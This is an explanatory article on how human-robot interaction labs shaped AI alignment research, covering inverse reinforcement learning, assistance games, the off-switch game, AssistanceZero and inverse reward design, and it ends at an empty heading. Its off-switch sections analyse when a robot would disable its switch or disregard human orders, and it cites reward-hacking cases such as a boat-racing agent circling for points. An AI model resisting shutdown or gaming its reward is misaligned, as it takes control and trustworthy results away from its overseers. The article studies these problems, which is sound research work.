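# How Human-Robot Interaction Labs Supplied Ideas and Researchers to AI Alignment

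## Human-robot interaction labs and the problem of telling a robot what to do

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of robots that work with, around or for people. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. The two fields developed separately but share a good deal of mathematics and a number of researchers. From about 2015, a small group of university HRI labs, above all one at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out ways for a machine to learn a person's aims from their behaviour. Anca Dragan, who founded the Berkeley lab, now directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and some of Dragan's former students and collaborators work at other companies that build the most capable AI models.

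It is debatable how much credit robotics deserves for supplying ideas and researchers to alignment. Many of the researchers involved also belonged to a Berkeley centre devoted to AI safety, and many graduates of the labs never worked on alignment.

### Why robots met the problem early

Most research on robot motion has aimed to get the robot to its goal without hitting anything. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this functional motion. It is enough for an industrial arm working alone, but not for an arm that clears a table alongside a person, who watches the arm, guesses where it is going and moves accordingly. The person also has preferences about how near the arm may come or how fast it should move, which nobody has written down.

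HRI labs study such situations using mathematical models and experiments with volunteers. Dragan's thesis follows a common order, starting with a mathematical model of the person, then an algorithm that uses the model, and finally a test in which people work beside a real robot. The Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon works with assistive arms, quadrotors, four-legged robots and autonomous cars.

Self-driving cars illustrate the difficulty. Dorsa Sadigh, who runs an HRI lab at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine for *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that people asked what they want from an autonomous car will answer "collision avoidance", but that this is only one of their many preferences. A car designed only to avoid collisions drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh had often sat behind a self-driving car that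 had stopped in the street, as programmed, to avoid something like a drifting plastic bag.

In an interview with Conn (2017), *Anca Dragan Interview*, Dragan said that AI researchers had always defined a rational agent as one that maximises a known measure of success, but that "there is no gospel specifying utility", and even experts are bad at writing it down. Robotics had already run into this problem twice, because its definition of good motion left people out and its methods for learning from demonstrations assumed that people demonstrate perfectly. Dragan expected the rest of AI to face the same problem. Much of the field could still put it off at the time, because researchers were training their systems on video games that came with a score.

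### States, actions and rewards

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, whether a program, a robot or a person. Researchers usually describe its task as a *Markov decision process*, which has four main parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world got there. For a car, the state might include the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, the actions are steering and acceleration, and the rule covers physics and the habits of other drivers.

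The *reward function* is the numerical score that designers build an agent to maximise. In robotics it is often a weighted sum of features. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a toy robot that crosses a room with a rug. Its reward function has three weights, for keeping off the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. Each path through the room, called a trajectory, earns a total score, and the best trajectory depends on the weights. Anything the designer leaves out has in effect a weight of zero, so the robot will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in the score.

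In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out behaviours, and those that raise the reward become more likely. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed the approach in 1998 and refined it with Andrew Ng. The approach appeals to robotics labs because most people can drive a car or set a table far more easily than they can list the weights that describe doing it well.

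The first of two difficulties with this inference is that several goals can usually explain the same behaviour. At the University of Texas at Austin, Scott Niekum's lab showed a two-armed robot a person putting a fork to the left of a plate. According to Quanta Magazine, the robot could not at first tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, and it needed a few more demonstrations to find the pattern. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

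The other difficulty is that people make mistakes. If a robot treats each demonstration as perfect, one careless turn of the wheel is enough to rule out the driver's real goal. The robot needs to model people as usually, but not always, choosing the better action.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The model that these labs settled on gives every option some chance and gives better options a greater one:

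P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Dividing the right-hand side by the sum of the same expression over all the options the person had turns it into a probability. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. Only differences in reward matter, since a constant added to every option's reward cancels out. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

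Suppose a robot watches someone choose between two routes and does not know whether the person has aim A or aim B. Under A the first route is worth 1 and the second 0, and under B the values are reversed. Let β = 2, and let the robot begin with even odds. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the model gives:

- P(first route, given A) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.88
- P(first route, given B) = 1 / (7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.12

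The person takes the first route. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these figures by the prior belief of 0.5 and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

P(A, given first route) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88

One observation has raised the robot's belief in A from 50 to 88 per cent. If the person takes the same route the next day, that belief rises to about 98 per cent, and if they take the other route, it falls back to 50. The size of these changes depends heavily on β. The first observation would have raised belief in A to only 62 per cent with β = 0.5, and to more than 99 with β = 5. A robot that overestimates how reliable people are will therefore draw confident conclusions from weak evidence, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) identifies overestimating β as particularly harmful.

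The same calculation works for other kinds of behaviour once researchers specify the options the person chose from. In a comparison, the person sees two options. In a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues point out, the options are all the paths the person could have taken, though nobody lists them. A demonstration can therefore carry more information. In their room with the rug, a comparison between two paths that both end at the goal shows whether the person minds the rug but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration gives evidence about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else and did not. However, the sum over every possible path is usually too large to compute, so researchers either approximate it or stop tracking degrees of belief and look for the one reward function that makes the behaviour most likely.

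Psychologists and economists use this formula widely, and HRI labs did not invent it. There are several independent arguments for it. *Jeon and colleagues* derive it for a person who settles for a good enough option. Of all the patterns of choice that reach a given average quality, it is the one that assumes least about the rest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also traces it to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which states that the relative odds of two options do not change when a third joins them. Robotics researchers added the habit of applying the formula to almost anything a person does near a robot. Its use has since spread well beyond robots. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on a reward function fitted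 to human judgments. People depart from the model in systematic ways, and this began to matter in practice once robots started learning from physical corrections.

### Motion that shows its purpose

Dragan's first well-known work used a similar model in the opposite direction, with the person inferring the robot's aim and the robot planning its motion accordingly. When a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand side by side, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls its motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which here is a straight reach. To an observer who does not know the goal, the straight reach is ambiguous until late. Legible motion lets that observer work out the goal quickly and confidently. To plan it, the robot estimates what the observer believes at each moment. It assumes that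 people expect efficient movement, so a wasteful way of reaching the left-hand object counts as evidence for the right-hand one. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the score for a path as the average probability the observer assigns to the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. When Dragan's software maximised legibility, the arm swung out to one side, away from the object it was not reaching for. Animators exaggerate movement for the same reason, but nobody had programmed the robot to do it. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that legibility rose as long as the path stayed within a set bound around the expected one, but that beyond the bound the motion confused people and their confidence fell. The thesis reports that when people worked beside the robot, legible motion made for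 better teamwork than predictable motion, though the gap between predictable and merely functional motion was larger. Dragan also applied the model to people, so that a robot could guess from an operator's inputs what the operator was trying to reach, and help.

### Four labs and a centre

After finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, Dragan moved to Berkeley and set up the InterACT Lab. Three researchers with Berkeley doctorates later started their own labs. The start dates below show when each founder moved to the university, except for the Intent Lab, whose date is that of its first listed event.

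| Lab | Founder | Start | Link to Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterACT Lab, Berkeley | Anca Dragan | 2015 or 2016 | Part of the university |
| ILIAD (Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group), Stanford | Dorsa Sadigh | 2017 | Doctorate in 2017; worked with Dragan towards its end |
| Safe Robotics Laboratory, Princeton | Jaime Fernández Fisac | August 2020 | Doctorate with Shankar Sastry, Claire Tomlin and Dragan |
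| Intent Lab, Carnegie Mellon | Andrea Bajcsy | By autumn 2023 | Doctorate with Dragan and Tomlin |

The labs describe similar methods. In the biography *Anca Dragan*, Dragan lists optimal control, planning, estimation, learning and cognitive science. Stanford ILIAD lists game theory, cognitive science and optimisation among its tools, and the Intent Lab combines control and game theory with Bayesian inference and deep learning. In *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, Fernández Fisac of Princeton puts more weight on safety assurances and extends the work to dialogue systems.

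The three younger labs also have roots outside InterACT, and the Princeton lab belongs as much to control engineering as to HRI. Sadigh and Fernández Fisac began their doctorates in 2012 and 2013, while Dragan was still a student in Pittsburgh. Sadigh trained in control theory and formal methods, which check mathematically whether a system meets its specification. In *Dorsa Sadigh*, Sadigh recalls that Dragan joined the faculty near the end of Sadigh's doctorate, and describes Dragan as a role model after a series of male advisers. Nash (2019), in *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac*, names Dragan as one of Fernández Fisac's three supervisors. Bajcsy had two, according to NVIDIA's *Andrea Bajcsy*.

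The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Russell's leadership, with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project. Russell's interest in the problem had little to do with robots. On sabbatical in Paris in 2014, he decided that the purpose of AI should be to improve the overall quality of human experience, which left the question of how a machine could know what that was. A conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom some months later suggested an answer: machines that do not know what people prefer could use inverse reinforcement learning to find out.

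Dragan was one of CHAI's principal investigators. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* also lists Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist, and Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, among the faculty, and Sadigh and Fernández Fisac among the alumni. The dates beside the alumni's names are for their doctorates, which began before the centre existed. Sadigh finished hers in 2017, so she could have overlapped with the centre for little more than a year.

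By January 2017 the two lines of thought had become hard to separate. Dragan, speaking for Berkeley, told Conn that an agent should be uncertain about its objective and should treat what people do as "valuable observations" about the true one. That describes the route calculation, and it is also Russell's answer to the question from Paris. By then Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, had worked with his three supervisors, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, to turn the idea into a formal game between a person and a robot.

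## Assistance games and the off-switch game

The assistance game grew out of two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to make robots helpful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot aim to earn reward for the person. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as they would if no robot were there, which leaves no room for teaching. Someone who wanted a robot to learn to make coffee would show it where to find more coffee, warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate and let it try.

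Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is what researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a robot. Each has a set of actions, and the next state of the world depends on what both of them do. The reward function contains a parameter, θ, that represents what the person wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and earn the same reward. Teaching and learning don't have to be built in, because both players earn more when the robot has a better estimate of θ.

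Solving the game means finding the pair of strategies with the highest average reward. Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general, but here the only private information is θ. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that names an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-player problem in which part of the state is hidden. The robot's current belief about θ sums up everything useful in the history of play, so the best strategies depend only on that belief and the state of the world.

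The reduced problem is hard to solve in practice, because with 10 actions and 20 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 10^20 rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. It also removes the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. The coordinator also represents a plan that the two players agree on before the game begins, and the 2016 paper concedes that no one can program a real person to follow such a plan.

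### Why an expert makes a poor teacher

Robots often learn by watching a person demonstrate a task, and then work alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that the person should not simply demonstrate the best action. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

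A person who understands how the robot learns can have a reason not to act like the expert it expects. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour learns only that staples are worth more, and it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

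The experiments tested this with simulated people, on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each run the person steered the robot, and in the second half the robot started from a random square and moved by itself. In the expert demonstration, the person went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides its location. In the instructive demonstration, the person gave up some reward to visit each of the good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward function more accurately and lost less reward afterwards when it learned from instructive demonstrations, whether the reward had 3 features or 10. A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. An intermediate setting worked best, because a robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it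 assumes the person is perfectly rational, it cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path.

The paper compares its method for planning demonstrations to Dragan's work on legible motion, but with the roles reversed, so that the person chooses movements that reveal a goal to the robot. The method therefore draws directly on robotics. The paper also acknowledges earlier work by Alan Fern and colleagues, who modelled a digital assistant that infers a user's hidden goal and helps with it. Their model treated the user as part of the environment, so the user had no reason to teach the assistant.

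### The off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep itself running. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." AI researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Soares's group tried to make a machine accept shutdown by adding a term to its objective. At best they got a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

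*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as an assistance game with a single round. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Only the person knows what the action is worth to them. Suppose that, on the robot's evidence, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

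| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a judge who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

A perfect judge allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is 4 more than acting, so the robot leaves its switch alone. It defers, even though its designers have not told it to value obedience, because the person presses the switch only when the action is bad, and stopping a bad action serves the robot's own objective. With a perfect judge, this holds however confident the robot is, as long as it gives both outcomes some chance.

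The argument holds only if the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

If the person errs with probability e, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better to ignore them.

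The threshold of 0.4 equals the chance that the action is bad, and this follows from the payoffs. If the robot puts the probability of a good action at p, where p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, which means that the person must be wrong less often than the robot would be on its own. At p = 0.99, the robot does better to act than to defer to someone who errs in two cases out of a hundred. At p = 1, any chance of human error makes deferring worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when people are not fully rational, a robot that estimates their preferences with a machine learning model will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving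 a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off.

A constant error rate is a simplification. The paper uses the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is:

σ² × S − |μ| × C

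S is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The more uncertain the robot is about the action's value, the more reason it has to defer, as long as the person is at least slightly more likely to allow better actions.

In the paper's simulation of a product sold to many customers, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it defers more and achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

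### When deference runs out

Three objections followed, the first from the same group. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who gives a robot an order in every round, which the robot may follow or ignore. They proved that a robot that acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. The robot eventually gains more from acting independently when the person is less reliable, but the gain takes longer because the person's orders are weaker evidence of their preferences.

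All of this assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. Milli and colleagues found that if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. If the model includes things the person doesn't care about, the robot obeys more than it should but still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. A robot that picks the preferences that best explain its orders (the maximum likelihood estimate) should nearly always follow the first order it receives, so if it doesn't, its model is probably missing something, and they suggest that it fall back on obedience.

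In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. In the off-switch example, if every aim on the robot's list makes the action good, then p = 1, and the robot can explain a press of the switch only as a mistake. Further presses will not change this, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that began at zero. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something smaller, such as one short module that engineers have verified, rather than on the whole reward function and all the starting probabilities being correct. Carey also describes difficulties with simple ways of achieving this. The warning sign proposed by Milli's group partly addresses the problem of faulty models, but it too depends on a particular model of how people give orders.

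Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection he called the problem of fully updated deference, which applies even to a correct model. If a machine defers because people know something that it does not, it can do better by learning it from them and then acting alone. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it has no further reason to defer.

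Suppose the robot can disable its switch, watch the person until it knows whether the action is good, and then decide. If watching doesn't reduce the payoff, that plan is worth 6. Leaving the switch on is worth 6 − 10e, which is less if the person ever errs. *The Off-Switch Game* lists this among its limitations. In its model, the robot learns only from the person's decision about the switch, but a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

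The theorems in *Should Robots be Obedient?* amount to a version of one reply to Yudkowsky. A machine that has really learned what people want will do what they want, and if it then refuses a mistaken order, people are better off by their own standards. People may also know facts about the world that the machine lacks, so it has a reason to keep listening even when it knows their preferences exactly.

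The two sides disagree about what an off switch is for. A switch meant to supply missing information can safely matter less as the machine learns, but one meant to protect people from a badly designed machine has to work even when the machine is both certain and wrong. The off-switch result does not cover that case, and Carey's scenarios show that the machine's incentive to accept correction can disappear there. The critics are right that the machine still has to be built well, even though uncertainty about the reward gives a well-built machine a reason to accept correction.

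### Reading actions as messages

In the office-supplies example, the person changed their behaviour to inform the robot. A robot that expects this can learn more from what the person does. Fernández Fisac, Dragan, Tom Griffiths and seven others developed the idea in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which draws on psychologists' accounts of how people teach and learn. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly for what they convey, and a *pragmatic* robot interprets those actions as choices made with an observer in mind. A *literal* robot assumes that the person is only trying to do the task. When Malik and colleagues solved larger assistance games, the best strategies were pedagogic and pragmatic, although nobody had built that in.

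Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a case in which the difference determines who is in control. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a wider shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. The person places one block, and then the robot places the last.

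Suppose the robot begins with a probability of 0.2 that the person wants the wider shape. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the wider shape would certainly do that, and someone who wants the L would do it half the time, since either order works. A literal robot therefore calculates:

P(wider shape, given side block) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The L is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes an L. The result would also have been an L if the person had started with the top block. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wider shape is below 1/3, no move by the person can get that shape built. Treating the person as more rational does not help, because 1/3 is already the threshold for a perfectly rational person who ignores the robot.

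If the person anticipates how the literal robot will respond, and that robot makes mistakes less often when it is more certain, then someone who wants the L does best to start with the top block, which removes all doubt. Only someone who wants the wider shape has a reason to start at the side. A pragmatic robot that follows this reasoning treats a side block as conclusive evidence for the wider shape, whatever it believed before, and the person regains control of the outcome. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough for the best possible play in any game where the person can signal every aim unambiguously without giving anything up.

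Few real tasks are so tidy, and the paper tests its method by calculation, without human builders. If a person wants an L but doesn't know the convention and starts at the side, they will get the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot. Other researchers have criticised pragmatic robots for this dependence on how people think. The paper argues that such robots respond more strongly to what people do, and so give people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That is a fair answer when people have time to learn the convention, but it is weaker when they are using the robot for the first time.

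### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers tested assistance games on simple grids with about ten possible goals, and much larger games looked infeasible. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, prove how hard the general problem is. They consider a person and an assistant who play many rounds and start without a shared language. The person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only what the person does and the reward that follows. The researchers give efficient algorithms that in the long run guarantee about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the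 worst case, so typical tasks may be easier. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too.

The best evidence that large assistance games can work in practice comes from Berkeley. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested one in the video game Minecraft. A person has the plan of a house, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help build it. They build in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block, counting air. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block correctly adds 1 point, and doing so incorrectly subtracts 1. Volunteers built the original houses, and the tests used ones that were not in the training set. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

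The group first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts behaviour directly in response to reward, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Because it did not know the plan, it usually put blocks in the wrong place, so the clearest early signal was that building loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but the group warned in its paper that this change could be dangerous, because an assistant might then gain by keeping the person from acting.

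AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. AlphaZero can do this because the rules of the game fix what each move leads to. An assistant knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero's neural network learns to predict both. It has four outputs:

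- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

The program plans by simulating sequences of actions. It draws the person's moves from the last output and averages the reward over the possible houses in the third output. After each batch of games, training adjusts the predictions towards the actual house and the person's actual moves. Training therefore uses the house plan, which is never available to the assistant while it plays.

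Training also needs a simulated person, and the Boltzmann-rational model did badly in that role. One player, trained by reinforcement learning to approximate that model, finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Players that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, finishing 9 per cent. The group settled on a mixture, which plans ahead but stays close to the imitated behaviour and finished 26 per cent. Assistants that had trained with the purely reward-driven players were the least helpful to the other players. This suggests that the Boltzmann-rational model, on which much of this research rests, may be a poor substitute for real people, at least in long tasks where they hesitate and make errors.

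The table gives average results with simulated people. The first comparison used a player that purely imitates, and the second used the mixture.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
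| Mixture | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Mixture | Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Mixture | Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Mixture | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two pretrained assistants stand in for familiar products. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, much as the coding tool GitHub Copilot predicts the next lines of a program. The group made the other by fine-tuning that model on recordings of an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of making a chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the next stage, RLHF, arguing that nobody can sensibly judge a single action such as a step to the left. The experiment therefore does not test their argument that assistance games avoid the faults of RLHF, such as rewarding an assistant for fooling the people who rate it.

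Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They were not told which assistant was which. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

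This is the kind of inference from correction that the 2016 papers described, learned in a setting far too large to solve exactly. It shows that assistance games can produce a useful helper, but not that such a helper would accept shutdown, since the game had no off switch. The study also illustrates how hard it is to separate robotics from AI safety. Dragan and Russell both co-wrote it, and its funding came from an Open Philanthropy grant to Russell's centre and a grant to Dragan from a US government programme on human-centred computing.

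### Goals in ordinary language

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might train a chatbot. Messages would replace building actions, and a written task description would replace the plan. One language model would play the user, and another, which can see the description, would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. In programming, it would also have a reason to look for bugs the user had not noticed, because the reward would depend on hidden tests.

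Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, and three colleagues took a different approach in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025). They leave existing language models unchanged and add an explicit record of what the user might want. They argue that the original game assumes that the person's goal stays fixed and that designers can list the possible goals beforehand, and that both assumptions fail in conversation. A shopper may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve people, and mention only when asked that it must contain no dairy. Their *open-universe assistance game* replaces the single fixed θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language.

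Exact solutions are infeasible, so their system, Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue (GOOD), uses language models to approximate each step. After every exchange, one model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation and discards those that no longer do. In one version, a model then compares the sets two at a time and judges which is more likely. The share of comparisons a set wins estimates its probability, and further comparisons make the estimate more certain. The assistant acts on sets with a high estimated probability and little uncertainty, and can ask the user about the rest. A designer can read the list of goal sets at any point, unlike a belief stored in the weights of a neural network.

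The group tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming, against assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat these assistants on the finished task, but cost somewhat more per round. This evidence is weaker than the Minecraft evidence because language models played the users and gave most of the scores, although on a small sample their ratings of the assistant's actions agreed closely with those of human judges. The best version varied, so the tests did not establish one method that a designer could rely on everywhere.

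In a separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method ranked the correct answer first every time it was among 20 candidate goals, while asking a model directly succeeded in 56 to 63 per cent of cases. When the system had to come up with the candidates itself, the pairwise method fell to 33 per cent, slightly below a model that just read the question and answered it. Language models have made it much easier to write down possible aims, but an assistant still cannot infer an aim that is missing from its list, a weakness that Milli's group and Carey identified in 2017.

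## Inverse reward design

In an assistance game, the person keeps acting alongside the robot, whereas in ordinary engineering a designer writes a reward function, checks that the robot behaves well in a few tests and then leaves it to work alone. The written reward function is a *proxy reward*, which may differ from what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues asked what a robot should conclude from a proxy that might be wrong.

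"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot encounters lava, it takes the shortest route, straight through, because Alice never thought of lava and her reward function doesn't penalize it.

AI researchers call this a *negative side effect*, in which the agent damages something the designer left out of the reward. King Midas made the same mistake when he forgot to exempt his food from turning to gold. In *reward hacking*, the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can eject the dust and collect it again, and an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles picking up points instead of finishing the race. In both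 kinds of failure, the proxy reward worked in the situations the designer had in mind but failed in others.

### A written reward as evidence

Like inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design infers what a person wants, but it starts from a reward function they wrote instead of from behaviour, and it takes into account the setting they wrote it for. Alice's tests contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same in them whether or not her reward function penalised lava. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

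The method applies the Boltzmann-rational model to the designer. The better a proxy's results in the training environment, judged by what the designer really wants, the more likely the designer is to write it. Let w be the weights of the true reward and p the weights of the proxy. Let F(p) be the average feature totals, such as steps on grass, that the robot collects in the training environment when it optimises p. Multiplying each total by its true weight and adding up the results gives w·F(p), the true value of that behaviour. The model is then:

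P(p | w) = exp(β × w·F(p)) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns the formula round to give the robot's belief about the true reward:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·F(p)) / Z(w)

The normalising term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·F(q)) over every proxy q that the designer could have written. Without it, the robot would favour any true reward that gives high scores to all behaviour. Suppose there are two possible proxies and β = 1. Under true reward A they lead to behaviour worth 5 and 4, and under true reward B to behaviour worth 1 and 0. The designer writes the first proxy. Without Z(w), A would look exp(5)/exp(1), or about 55, times as likely as B. But the first proxy is better by exactly 1 under both rewards, so the designer's choice is not evidence for either. Dividing by Z(w) gives a likelihood of 0.73 in each case.

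This term is also what makes the calculation expensive. The designer could have written any of an enormous number of proxies, and finding F(q) for just one of them means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell's group tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans a route for each and adds up only those. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over all paths of exp(w × the path's features))^β

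This amounts to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on imaginary data. The robot works out how it would have behaved in training under the proxy reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst case

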